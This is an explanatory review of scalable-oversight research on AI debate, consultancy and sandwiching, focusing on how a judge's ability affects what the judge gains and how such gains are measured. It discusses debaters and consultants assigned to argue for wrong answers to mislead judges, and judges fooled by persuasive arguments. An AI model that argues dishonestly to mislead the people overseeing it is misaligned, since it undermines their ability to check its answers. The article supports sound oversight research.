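# Judge ability in experiments on AI debate and sandwiching

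## What is being asked, and how a judge's gain is measured

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. A person who trains or relies on such a system must decide whether its answers are right, often without being able to work them out alone. Researchers have proposed several oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures for a weaker party to check a stronger one, and have tested some of them on people since 2022. The participant who must pick the correct answer is called the judge, and in many experiments the judge is a language model rather than a person.

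Judges differ in what they know and in how well they follow an argument, but most published results are averages over all judges. A protocol could average 80% correct by bringing every judge to 80%, or by making good judges excellent while doing nothing for poor ones. The difference matters for using these protocols on future systems because, as systems improve, every human judge becomes weak by comparison. A protocol that works only for judges nearly as able as the system will eventually stop working, and experiments with judges of different ability are one of the few ways to detect this in advance.

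### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the best-known protocol. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument, which the agents choose because each thinks it will decide the matter, and never sees a full list of considerations about either place.

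The argument for debate depends on what the three researchers call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and agents trained to win learn to be honest.

In the 2018 design, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the sides in advance instead, with one debater arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge then chooses between two answers, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

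Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in experiments at New York University. The judge sees the same two answers but talks to only one adviser, the consultant, who argues for an answer assigned by coin flip. The judge can question the consultant and decides when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a single debater, which keeps the amount of argument per round equal. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound true. Because the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes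 the consultant scores 50%, and a judge who scores higher has managed to tell good advice from bad.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a kind of experiment that can test any protocol, including debate. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, the experts. The less capable group tries to get good answers from the model without help from the experts, who then score the result. Her running example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that had learned a lot of medicine and also a lot of medical misinformation. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first experiment based on this proposal, using known answers in place of the experts to score the result.

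Cotra also gave the clearest reason for studying judges of different ability. Sandwiching needs someone who knows better than the model, and no such person exists once a model is better than every human at the task. She hoped to extrapolate instead. If similar tools had worked in several domains "and for humans at multiple different capability levels", she saw no particular reason why they should fail once models went from slightly below the best humans to slightly above. This argument covers only a small step beyond the best humans, and it needs data on how a protocol's benefit changes as the judge gets weaker, which can't be found from a single average.

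### Hidden text and missing skill

Most early debate experiments took their questions from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The researchers hired 22 writers to read long texts, mostly science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and write multiple-choice questions with four options each. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To find the questions that require careful reading, the researchers gave five other people 45 seconds per question, 40 to skim or search the text and 5 to choose an answer. The questions that a majority of these readers got wrong make up a subset called QuALITY-HARD, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. When three new readers answered without a time limit, their majority answer was correct on 93.5% of a sample of the whole set and 89.1% of the hard questions.

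Michael and colleagues turned these into debate questions by keeping the correct answer and the wrong one that careful readers most often named as the best distractor. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only short quotations that the debaters chose and the software verified as genuine. These quotations could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. Because unlimited rounds would eventually have revealed the whole story, each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

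This is an information gap, because the judge is weaker only in being unable to see some of the evidence. Irving and colleagues recommended this approach in 2018, when few AI systems outperformed people at anything worth debating. They wrote that one could replace "thinks better" with "knows more". A judge in such an experiment who had the story and half an hour to read it would not need a debater.

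In a skill gap, the judge cannot answer because they lack knowledge or reasoning ability that the debaters have, even if they can see all the same material. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set up such a gap in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few lay people know well, such as mirror life, and human non-experts judged the debates. The researchers hid no text from the judges and relied on the debater model being more capable than its judges. This controls the gap less precisely than hiding a text does, since nobody can say exactly how much more a given judge would need to know.

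The two gaps test different things about a judge. When the text is hidden and the story is fictional, nobody can answer from prior knowledge. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial probability for either answer was between 45% and 55%. Starting accuracy, which is how often a judge is right before the protocol or without it, is then about 50% for everyone, so it can't be used to tell which judges are more able. The ability that matters must be skill in weighing arguments and quotations, and the experimenter has to measure it another way or infer it from the debate results. With a skill gap, starting accuracy varies from judge to judge and can be used to measure ability, although doing so creates statistical problems.

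### Three ways in which ability could matter

Irving and colleagues supply reasoning for three different relations between a judge's ability and the judge's gain.

One possibility is that the protocol substitutes for ability, so that weak judges gain most and end up near the strong ones. The argument for this comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If a powerful agent proposes a solution for it to check, it can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If a second agent attacks the first and the two alternate for many rounds, the same algorithm can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class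 of problems solvable with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some enormous number, too many for any judge to count. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, giving two counts that add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again and Bob points again, until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has only had to add, subtract and test one number for primality. If both debaters play perfectly, a brilliant mathematician would judge no better than a careful schoolchild with a primality test.

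Much depends on that proviso. In the original framework, the honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of computing steps to defend the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. This reduces the computation the honest debater needs but leaves open what happens when the judge makes mistakes.

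The other two relations assume that judges are not perfect algorithms. Ability and protocol may multiply each other, with able judges gaining most because only they can use what the debate offers. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues worry that sophisticated arguments depend on concepts the judge lacks, or on reasoning, such as combining many pieces of weak evidence, whose soundness a debater would first have to explain. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may use premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Belief bias varies between people, and they cite 1997 work by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who could partly predict it from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. One remedy Irving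 and colleagues propose is to find out who judges well and give those people more weight.

Alternatively, the protocol may work only if the judge has some minimum ability. Irving and colleagues take their complexity argument to suggest a threshold of judge ability above which only the debaters' strength limits debate in practice, and they call it an open question whether humans are above it. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field unknown to the judge. The agents narrow the dispute to one inference about free functors, which the judge has never heard of. If both agents accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, the judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what any of these terms mean. A judge who cannot follow the logic has only the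 debaters' confidence to go on. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are any good at checking logical statements made of words they do not understand.

These relations can hold in different parts of the ability range. Judges below a floor might gain nothing, while above it the protocol might remove most of the remaining differences between judges. A study whose judges are all undergraduates at one university could then correctly find pure substitution among them, but the finding might not hold for judges outside that range of ability.

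### A judge who makes mistakes

The 2018 argument has no term for human error, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) add one in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They note that formal analyses of debate usually treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct, so in those analyses the judge cannot be wrong. Their own model is based on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. In it, a language model makes a claim and a person tests it with a series of small checks, rejecting it at the first failed check and accepting it once enough have passed.

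The error rate q is the highest probability that a check lets a false claim pass even when the person performs it perfectly. The person performs a check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim fails if the check can expose it and the person performs the check correctly, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). So a false claim survives one round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and the bounds for successive rounds multiply.

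In the paper's example, a model claims that a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet ten requirements, and the organizer checks one at random each round. A schedule with a single conflict passes a perfectly executed check nine times in ten, so q is 0.9. An organizer who makes no mistakes needs 29 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. An organizer who gets 99% of checks right also needs 29, and a good schedule then has at least about a 75% chance of passing them all. At 90% accuracy the number of checks rises only to 32, but the guarantee for a good schedule falls to 3%, because one mistake in any round can lead to its rejection. These figures assume that the model always supplies the right records. They are worst-case guarantees, and in practice some mistakes would not lead to a rejection. A modest difference between two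 people's accuracy on one check becomes a very large difference over the whole review, which illustrates the multiplying relation.

The same model implies a minimum reliability for the person doing the checking. Zhang and colleagues work through the example of a claim about the product of two matrices, using a quick randomized test that exposes a false claim at least half of the time. They want to accept false claims at most 5% of the time and reject true ones at most 10% of the time. Four tests are not enough, because a false claim could pass all four 6.25% of the time. With five tests and an AI model that answers adequately 99% of the time, the person must carry out each test correctly with a probability of about 98.9%. On these bounds, someone less reliable than that cannot meet both targets by adding tests, because each one is another chance to reject a true claim, and with six the requirement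 rises to about 99.3%.

There is also an upper limit to the ability at which the short tests help. The person could instead multiply the matrices directly, in one long calculation rather than five short ones. Under the assumed burden on attention and memory, this calculation is right 93.8% of the time, short of the required 95%, so the short tests are needed. If the assumed burden is halved, the direct calculation is right 96.6% of the time and the short tests are unnecessary. Greater expertise has a similar effect, since in the model it raises the load a person can handle at once. A protocol built from small checks should therefore help people of middling ability most, because people below the floor cannot perform the checks and experts do not need them.

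It is uncertain how much of this applies to real judges. Zhang and colleagues chose the burdens and reliabilities in the matrix example for illustration, and their simulations use language models on both sides. Their guarantees also require a known q, which a debate does not provide, unlike a random draw from a complete list. They do cite a 2020 trial in which each person saw a single step of an argument. Some participants caught invalid arguments, but judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is some evidence that splitting a task into pieces does not make the people who judge the pieces easily interchangeable.

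### Which judge gained more?

Suppose a debate raises a weak judge's accuracy from 50% to 70% and a strong judge's from 75% to 87.5%. Each of the three common measures of gain gives a different answer about which judge benefited more.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the protocol | 50% | 75% | |
| Accuracy with the protocol | 70% | 87.5% | |
| Gain (percentage points) | 20 | 12.5 | weak judge |
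| Share of the gap closed | 40% | 50% | strong judge |
| Odds ratio | 7/3 | 7/3 | neither |

The gain is accuracy with the protocol minus starting accuracy. This is 20 extra correct verdicts per hundred questions for the weak judge and 12.5 for the strong one. Someone deciding which judge's time to spend on debates probably wants this number.

The share of the gap closed is the gain divided by the distance from the starting accuracy to the best attainable accuracy. If perfect accuracy is attainable, the weak judge closed 20 of 50 points, or 40%, and the strong judge closed 12.5 of 25, or 50%. These are also the shares of each judge's errors that the debate removed. The measure suits sandwiching, where the aim is to match the experts, but it is sensitive to what one takes as the best attainable accuracy, so a share means little unless that ceiling is stated. With a ceiling of 90%, the shares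 become 50% and 83%. On QuALITY's hard questions, careful readers reached 89.1%, which is a natural ceiling for the four-option version. That is too low for the two-option questions that Michael and colleagues used, because they report that every untimed reader had answered those correctly.

The odds ratio compares odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The weak judge's odds go from 1:1 to 7:3 and the strong judge's from 3:1 to 7:1, so both are multiplied by 7/3, or about 2.3. One reason to use this scale is that in probability theory, evidence of a given strength multiplies a reasoner's odds by a fixed factor, whatever the odds were before. On that reading, both judges took the same amount of evidence from the debate. But equal evidence gives unequal gains in percentage points. With an odds ratio of 7/3, the gain is largest, about 21 points, for a judge who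 starts near 40%, and shrinks as starting accuracy rises above that. A judge who starts at 90% gains 5.5 points. So if every judge starts at 50% or better, a protocol that gives them all the same evidence will always appear to favour the weaker judges when gains are measured in points.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper had two judges of different strength, and its results show how much the choice of measure matters. Irving and colleagues trained two small image-recognition networks to identify handwritten digits, one from six random pixels and the other from four. The first was right 59.4% of the time and the second 48.2%. Two agents who could see the whole image then debated which digit it showed by revealing pixels in turn, with one of them arguing for a wrong digit fixed in advance. Accuracy rose to 88.9% for the six-pixel judge and 85.2% for the four-pixel judge. The weaker judge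 gained more in points, 37.0 against 29.5, and had the higher odds ratio, 6.2 against 5.5, but the shares of the gap closed were practically equal, at 71% and 73%. The difference between the judges shrank from eleven points to less than four, which looks like substitution. But the networks differed only in how many pixels they saw, which is an information gap, and the agents chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible games with full access to the judge, so the result is little evidence about people with different powers of reasoning.

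### Ceilings and lucky starts

Two effects can make weak judges appear to gain more when nothing of the kind has happened.

The ceiling effect is the simpler problem. A judge who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, while one who starts at 55% can gain up to 45. If a study plots gain against starting accuracy, this limit causes some of the downward slope. The odds ratio avoids the limit but becomes unstable near 100% accuracy, where one or two extra errors change the odds a lot. Harder questions help more, because they leave even the best judges room to improve. Hiding the text solves the problem almost completely, but, as already described, all judges then start at the same level, so starting accuracy no longer distinguishes them.

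Regression to the mean is easier to miss. Anyone who scores unusually badly on a short test was probably somewhat unlucky, and will on average do better next time without any help. If a hundred judges all have a true accuracy of 60% and each answers twenty questions before a debate, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If an experimenter splits them into two halves by score, the lower half will average about 51% and the upper half about 69%. If the judges then use a useless protocol and take a second test, both halves will average about 60%. The "weak" judges will have gained nearly 9 points and the "strong" ones will have lost nearly 9, although all the judges are equally able.

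How much regression to the mean distorts the results depends on how an experiment measures starting accuracy. One method, which Carro and colleagues attribute to earlier debate studies, is a separate baseline in which judges see the question and the candidate answers and reply directly. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating just before the debate and again just after. Asking the same judge twice shows who changed their mind and in which direction. But if the first answer is also used to sort judges into those who began right and those who began wrong, regression has its full effect, because judges who began wrong can only stay wrong or improve, and those who began right can only stay right or get worse. If every judge guessed between two options both times, on average half of those who began wrong would end up right, and half of those who began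 right would end up wrong. Counts of these changes need a comparison group that answers at the same two points, with a different protocol or none in between. For comparisons of ability, a cleaner remedy is to sort the judges by one set of questions, or by an outside test, and measure their starting accuracy on a different set.

### How many judgments it takes

Even a careful design needs a great many verdicts. The experiment measures the difference between weak judges' gain and strong judges' gain, and each gain is the difference between accuracy with the protocol and accuracy without it. The final number therefore combines four accuracies, each with its own sampling error.

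Suppose accuracy is near 75% in every cell and the two groups' gains truly differ by 10 points. A single verdict has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so with n independent verdicts per cell, the difference between the gains has variance 4 × 0.1875/n = 0.75/n. Studies conventionally aim for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.10 = 2.8 × √(0.75/n) gives n ≈ 590 per cell, or close to 2,400 verdicts across the four cells. Detecting that a protocol raises accuracy by 10 points for judges in general takes about 590 verdicts in total, a quarter as many.

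Detecting smaller differences takes many more verdicts. The gains in the worked example differ by 7.5 points, which would take over 1,000 verdicts per cell to detect. A difference of 5 points near 75% accuracy would take about 2,350. The formula also assumes independent verdicts, but twenty verdicts from one person give less information than twenty from different people. If each judge decides twenty cases, a correlation of only 0.05 between verdicts by the same person nearly doubles the number required. Testing the same judges with and without the protocol can offset some of this increase, to the extent that a judge's results in the two conditions are positively correlated.

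Human studies are small by this standard. Bowman and colleagues had five people on each of their two tasks, each answering the same 100 questions. Nineteen people, counting both debaters and judges, took part in the debates of Michael and colleagues. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human verdicts across five experiments, too few in total for even one of the four cells. Studies this small can detect a large difference between able and less able judges but will miss most moderate ones, so a finding of "no significant difference" between ability groups is weak evidence that the groups are alike. Language models are far cheaper to question, and Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 of their verdicts, enough to measure small differences among model judges with some precision.

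## Judges who could partly do the task alone: two tests from 2022

In 2022, two groups of researchers tested oversight protocols on people who could sometimes answer the questions without help. Both used QuALITY and gave judges the full story under a time limit. In one test, a chat assistant with access to the whole story raised judges' accuracy by 28 percentage points. In the other, judges who read opposing arguments by people who had studied the story did no better than judges who saw the accompanying quotations without the arguments.

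### Questioning a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, hired five participants for each of two tasks through the data-labelling firm Surge AI. One task used MMLU, a collection of four-option questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Many of these questions need specialized knowledge, so the participants faced a skill gap. The other task used QuALITY questions with all four options and a five-minute limit, although each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

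The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything. For QuALITY, the software gave the model the story, but participants had to ask it the question themselves. They could also reset the conversation, which was useful because the model tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes. Participants were warned in the instructions that asking the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right. After each question, the software showed them the correct option, so they could learn which methods worked. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit of practice went to the unaided condition.

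| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gain (percentage points) | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| Share of the gap closed | 55% | 63% |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 3.5 |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times and answered from the version that a separate scoring model rated highest. The shares of the gap closed depend on the estimates of expert performance. The MMLU estimate is weak because the benchmark's creators assumed what a committee of experts would score, while the QuALITY estimate comes from real readers.

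The pair beat even the best-prompted model by about ten points on both tasks, which is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Bowman and colleagues report averages rather than individual results, adding that everyone exceeded 71% with the assistant. Without each person's unaided score, readers can't tell whether the weakest participants gained most. The averages also leave out the best participant on each task. One person scored 84% on MMLU unaided, against an average of 57% for the other four, and another scored 89% on QuALITY, against 49%. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score is about five points, so luck cannot explain these gaps. Bowman and colleagues thought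 the first person was unusually talented at trivia and the second at speed-reading.

Excluding these two participants made sense in a sandwiching experiment because both outscored the model. But they were the only strong judges, and each scored higher alone than the other participants did with the assistant. They therefore stood to gain less from its help and could lose more accuracy by trusting it. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help. With them included, starting accuracy would have been 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY.

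### Catching errors or adopting answers

A participant who asked the model each question directly and copied its reply would have scored 57% on MMLU and 59% on QuALITY. The participants clearly did better, but Bowman and colleagues do not count how many of the model's errors the participants caught. They describe the participants' methods, based on transcripts and notes. On MMLU, people learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before revealing the whole question, and presented each option as a separate true-or-false claim, with a reset in between, to expose inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check them. Bowman and colleagues think that good questioning led the model to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when asked directly. So the gain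 probably came partly from getting better answers out of the model and only partly from rejecting bad ones.

Careful questioning could still fail. One question asked which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant put two of the options to the model as true-or-false claims, in fresh conversations. The model wrongly rejected the authoritarian style, which was the correct answer. In one conversation it answered that democratic leaders got the most work out of their groups, and in the next that a "participative" style did better than the democratic one. The participant chose the democratic option despite this contradiction.

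Votes give an indirect test of whether participants merely adopted the model's answers. If all four participants on a task had done so, they would have made the same mistakes, and combining their answers would have gained little. Bowman and colleagues combined the answers in a vote weighted by confidence. On QuALITY, this raised assisted accuracy from 76.8% to 86.0%, so participants often made different errors. On MMLU, it raised assisted accuracy only from 75.4% to 78.0%, although the same kind of vote raised unaided accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0%. This suggests that the MMLU participants shared many of the model's errors. The evidence is thin, with four people and 100 questions per task, but it fits the difference between the tasks. QuALITY participants could check the model's claims against the story, while MMLU participants could only use their own knowledge and ask the same model more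 questions.

On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant, more than accuracy did, and the calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. On QuALITY, where unaided participants were underconfident, the error fell from 17 to 7 points. The combined MMLU vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong.

### Later evidence on who gains from an assistant

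Later studies tested many more people. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 Prolific workers to answer MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o given the full question. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself, and found that it had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. The way people asked was often the problem, with many leaving out information the model needed.

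Some participants answered each question alone before consulting the model. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If these rates were the same for everyone, a person who got 84% right alone would break even, and anyone better would do worse with the model. The rates surely vary, and more able people probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the calculation shows how an assistant that helps on average might not help someone like Bowman's excluded participants. Chang and colleagues also noticed in pilot studies that college mathematics was too hard for most people, who tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion, so they reduced the number of college questions. Weaker judges who accepted answers this way could only be as accurate as the model's first answer.

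Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, come closest to measuring gain by ability. They analysed data from 667 people with the same two models, using a statistical method that separately estimates a person's ability alone and with an AI, while allowing for question difficulty. GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. They found that people with high ability did best overall but those with lower ability gained the most, so the AI partly substituted for ability. Part of this pattern may come from measuring gains in percentage points, which favours low scorers.

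They also found that skill at working with an AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else knows and does not know, predicted skill at working with an AI. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), their estimate of the benefit of AI access for a user with a theory-of-mind score of zero is −0.07. The interval, from −0.84 to 0.70, is too wide to establish that such users gain nothing. Still, a judge's accuracy when working alone is evidently an incomplete measure of how well that judge will use a protocol.

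*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of many experiments, found that the strongest predictor of whether AI help improved human performance was whether the human or the AI was better alone. People with an AI did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. Most of these experiments tested ordinary advice from AI systems, not protocols meant to expose a dishonest one, so they are more relevant to Bowman's chat than to debate.

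### Reading one argument for each side

Debate did much worse in the tests at New York University. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), fourteen experienced freelancers read QuALITY stories and wrote arguments for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and one to three quotations from the story ("snippets"). Writers earned 10 cents for each judge who chose the answer they had argued for if it was correct, and 50 cents if it was wrong.

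The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They could read the question and its two options for as long as they liked. Then the whole story appeared and a 90-second timer started. One condition showed the story alone, another added the snippets for both answers, and a third added the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and no worker saw the same question twice.

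Parrish and colleagues give accuracy separately for three groups of questions, according to which earlier readers the wrong option had tempted:

| Readers tempted by the wrong option | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

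Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points (odds ratios between 0.80 and 0.92). A debate normally includes both evidence and arguments, and judges given both did slightly better than judges given the story alone, because of the snippets. The gains were 3.7, 1.0 and 5.2 points, with odds ratios of 1.2, 1.05 and 1.3. If perfect accuracy was attainable, the judges closed between 3% and 14% of the gap to it.

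The study was large enough to detect a useful effect. The released data cover 1,472 questions, with about 4,400 verdicts in each condition. That is also enough to detect a ten-point difference between the gains of abler and weaker judges, and Parrish and colleagues could have measured ability by each worker's accuracy with the story alone. But they report only correlations. Workers who did well with the story alone also tended to do well with snippets and arguments (a correlation of 0.43) and with snippets without arguments (0.30). Many of these workers had done only slightly more than ten tasks per condition, so their scores were noisy, which makes the correlations look weaker than they are. The arguments therefore did not erase differences in ability, as a perfect substitute for ability would have. But the correlations cannot show whether abler workers gained more or less than the others.

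The researchers suggested that the arguments failed because each side wrote without seeing the other's case and so could not point out its flaws. They proposed testing a debate with more than one turn.

### Adding a round of rebuttal

Later the same year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten new writers wrote counter-arguments to arguments from the earlier study, and could add new quotations. Judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. They had up to five minutes for each and could consult the story throughout. A comparison group saw the same quotations without the arguments.

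The judges were also better. The researchers selected 32 of 144 freelance applicants, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who were most accurate once they could see the story. This made the data less noisy, but it also selected people who were good at finding answers in a story on their own, and who should therefore need a debate least.

Judges could abstain, and the payments at first made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. Excluding abstentions, judges were right about 81% of the time without arguments and about 78% with them, both before and after the rebuttals. The difference was −3.3 points, with an odds ratio of 0.82. When the researchers raised the threshold for answering to 75%, accuracy was between 82% and 83% with and without arguments, and the odds ratio was practically 1. The share of the gap closed was therefore zero or negative, whatever ceiling one assumes. None of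 the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

Weak arguments do not explain this result. Members of the research team rated how close a sample of the arguments came to the best possible case, and every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10. They also judged that 90% of the rebuttals for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they opposed. They noticed that some questions were matters of interpretation, such as a story's mood, where both options were partly defensible. They suspected that such questions made reading comprehension especially hard to debate, and thought debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

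### Did the judges' own access make debate useless?

Michael and colleagues later offered a different explanation for both results. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so largely ignore their arguments. If this is right, debate should help judges least when they are best able to answer the questions on their own, and we can learn little from the null results about judges who cannot see the evidence.

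The single-turn study provides some support for this. The two arguments together could run to 1,000 characters, perhaps 170 words, but judges who had them took a median of 57 seconds, only 3 seconds longer than judges with snippets alone. They either read the arguments very quickly or spent less time on the story. In a survey of 91 of the workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them because they found them too misleading. Workers who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

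But access to the text cannot be the whole explanation, because Bowman's participants had it too. Their unaided score of 48.6% was on questions with four options, so it is hard to compare directly with a score on two. One can convert both by assuming that a judge either knows the answer or guesses at random. On that assumption, Bowman's participants knew about 31% of the answers unaided, and Parrish's Mechanical Turk workers, with the story alone, knew between 25% and 40%, depending on the group of questions. These starting points were similar, but that share rose to 69% for Bowman's participants with the chat assistant and reached only 35% to 43% for the workers with snippets and arguments. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, questions and time limits, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

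Bowman's participants used their access to the story to check the assistant's quotations, which made the assistant more useful. Snippets gave Parrish's judges a similar advantage, and helped most on the questions where judges with the story alone did worst. The arguments did the most harm on those same questions, lowering accuracy by 4.6 points. If the judges' own access to the story were the only problem, the arguments should have done the most good, or the least harm, there. The questions fall into only three groups, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

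The assistant and the arguments also offered quite different help. Bowman's model was meant to be helpful. Participants could ask it about anything they were missing, and it was right more often than they were. Parrish's judges could not ask anything, and knew that one of the two arguments was written to mislead. They were also slightly more likely to choose the answer with the longer argument, although the arguments for correct answers were not longer on average than those for wrong ones. Feedback cannot explain the difference in results, because both research groups gave it. This matters because *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) associates AI explanations with better joint performance only where people learn whether they were right.

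### Or were the debates too short?

Parrish and colleagues started with a different explanation, that the debates were too short to help. Their two-turn study is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because a full round of rebuttal did not change accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), language model judges were also equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates, and their accuracy rose as the debaters grew stronger, even in one-turn debates.

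Michael and colleagues suggest that the possibility of another round matters more than the number of rounds. When a debate has a fixed length, the writer of the last statement knows that nobody will answer it, and can mislead without being exposed. If the judge can always ask for another round, every statement risks a reply. Their own debates, which did help judges, lasted only 2.7 rounds on average. Parrish's writers had another reason not to worry about replies, because each wrote only one statement and took no further part in the debate.

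These studies cannot confirm either explanation. Michael and colleagues hid the story, let the debate run on and allowed the judge to ask questions, all at once, so their better result could come from any of the three changes. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment in which some judges can skim the story and others cannot, with fixed and open-ended debates in both groups. If skimming is the problem, hiding the story should make even a short debate useful. Open-ended debates should help even judges who can skim if the problem is the fixed ending. Sorting the judges by their accuracy with the story alone could also directly test whether people who are good at finding the answer themselves gain less from the debaters.

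## How individual judges differed in New York University's debates

Because Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, any difference between two judges must come from how they handled the debaters, or from chance. The experiments are therefore a first chance to study judging as a separate skill. The 2023 paper reports some figures on how much judges varied and classifies the mistakes behind wrong verdicts.

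### The judges and their scores

Nineteen people debated and judged between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Nearly all the judges were thus practised at argument, and each also spent time as a debater trying to mislead other judges. Their ability probably varied less than it would in the general public.

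The judge gave a probability for each answer before the debate and after each round. The final score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each further round the judge requested. A judge who says 50% and requests no further rounds scores −1. Before the deduction for rounds, a judge who ends at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, and one who ends at 99% scores −6.6 if wrong. Judges maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

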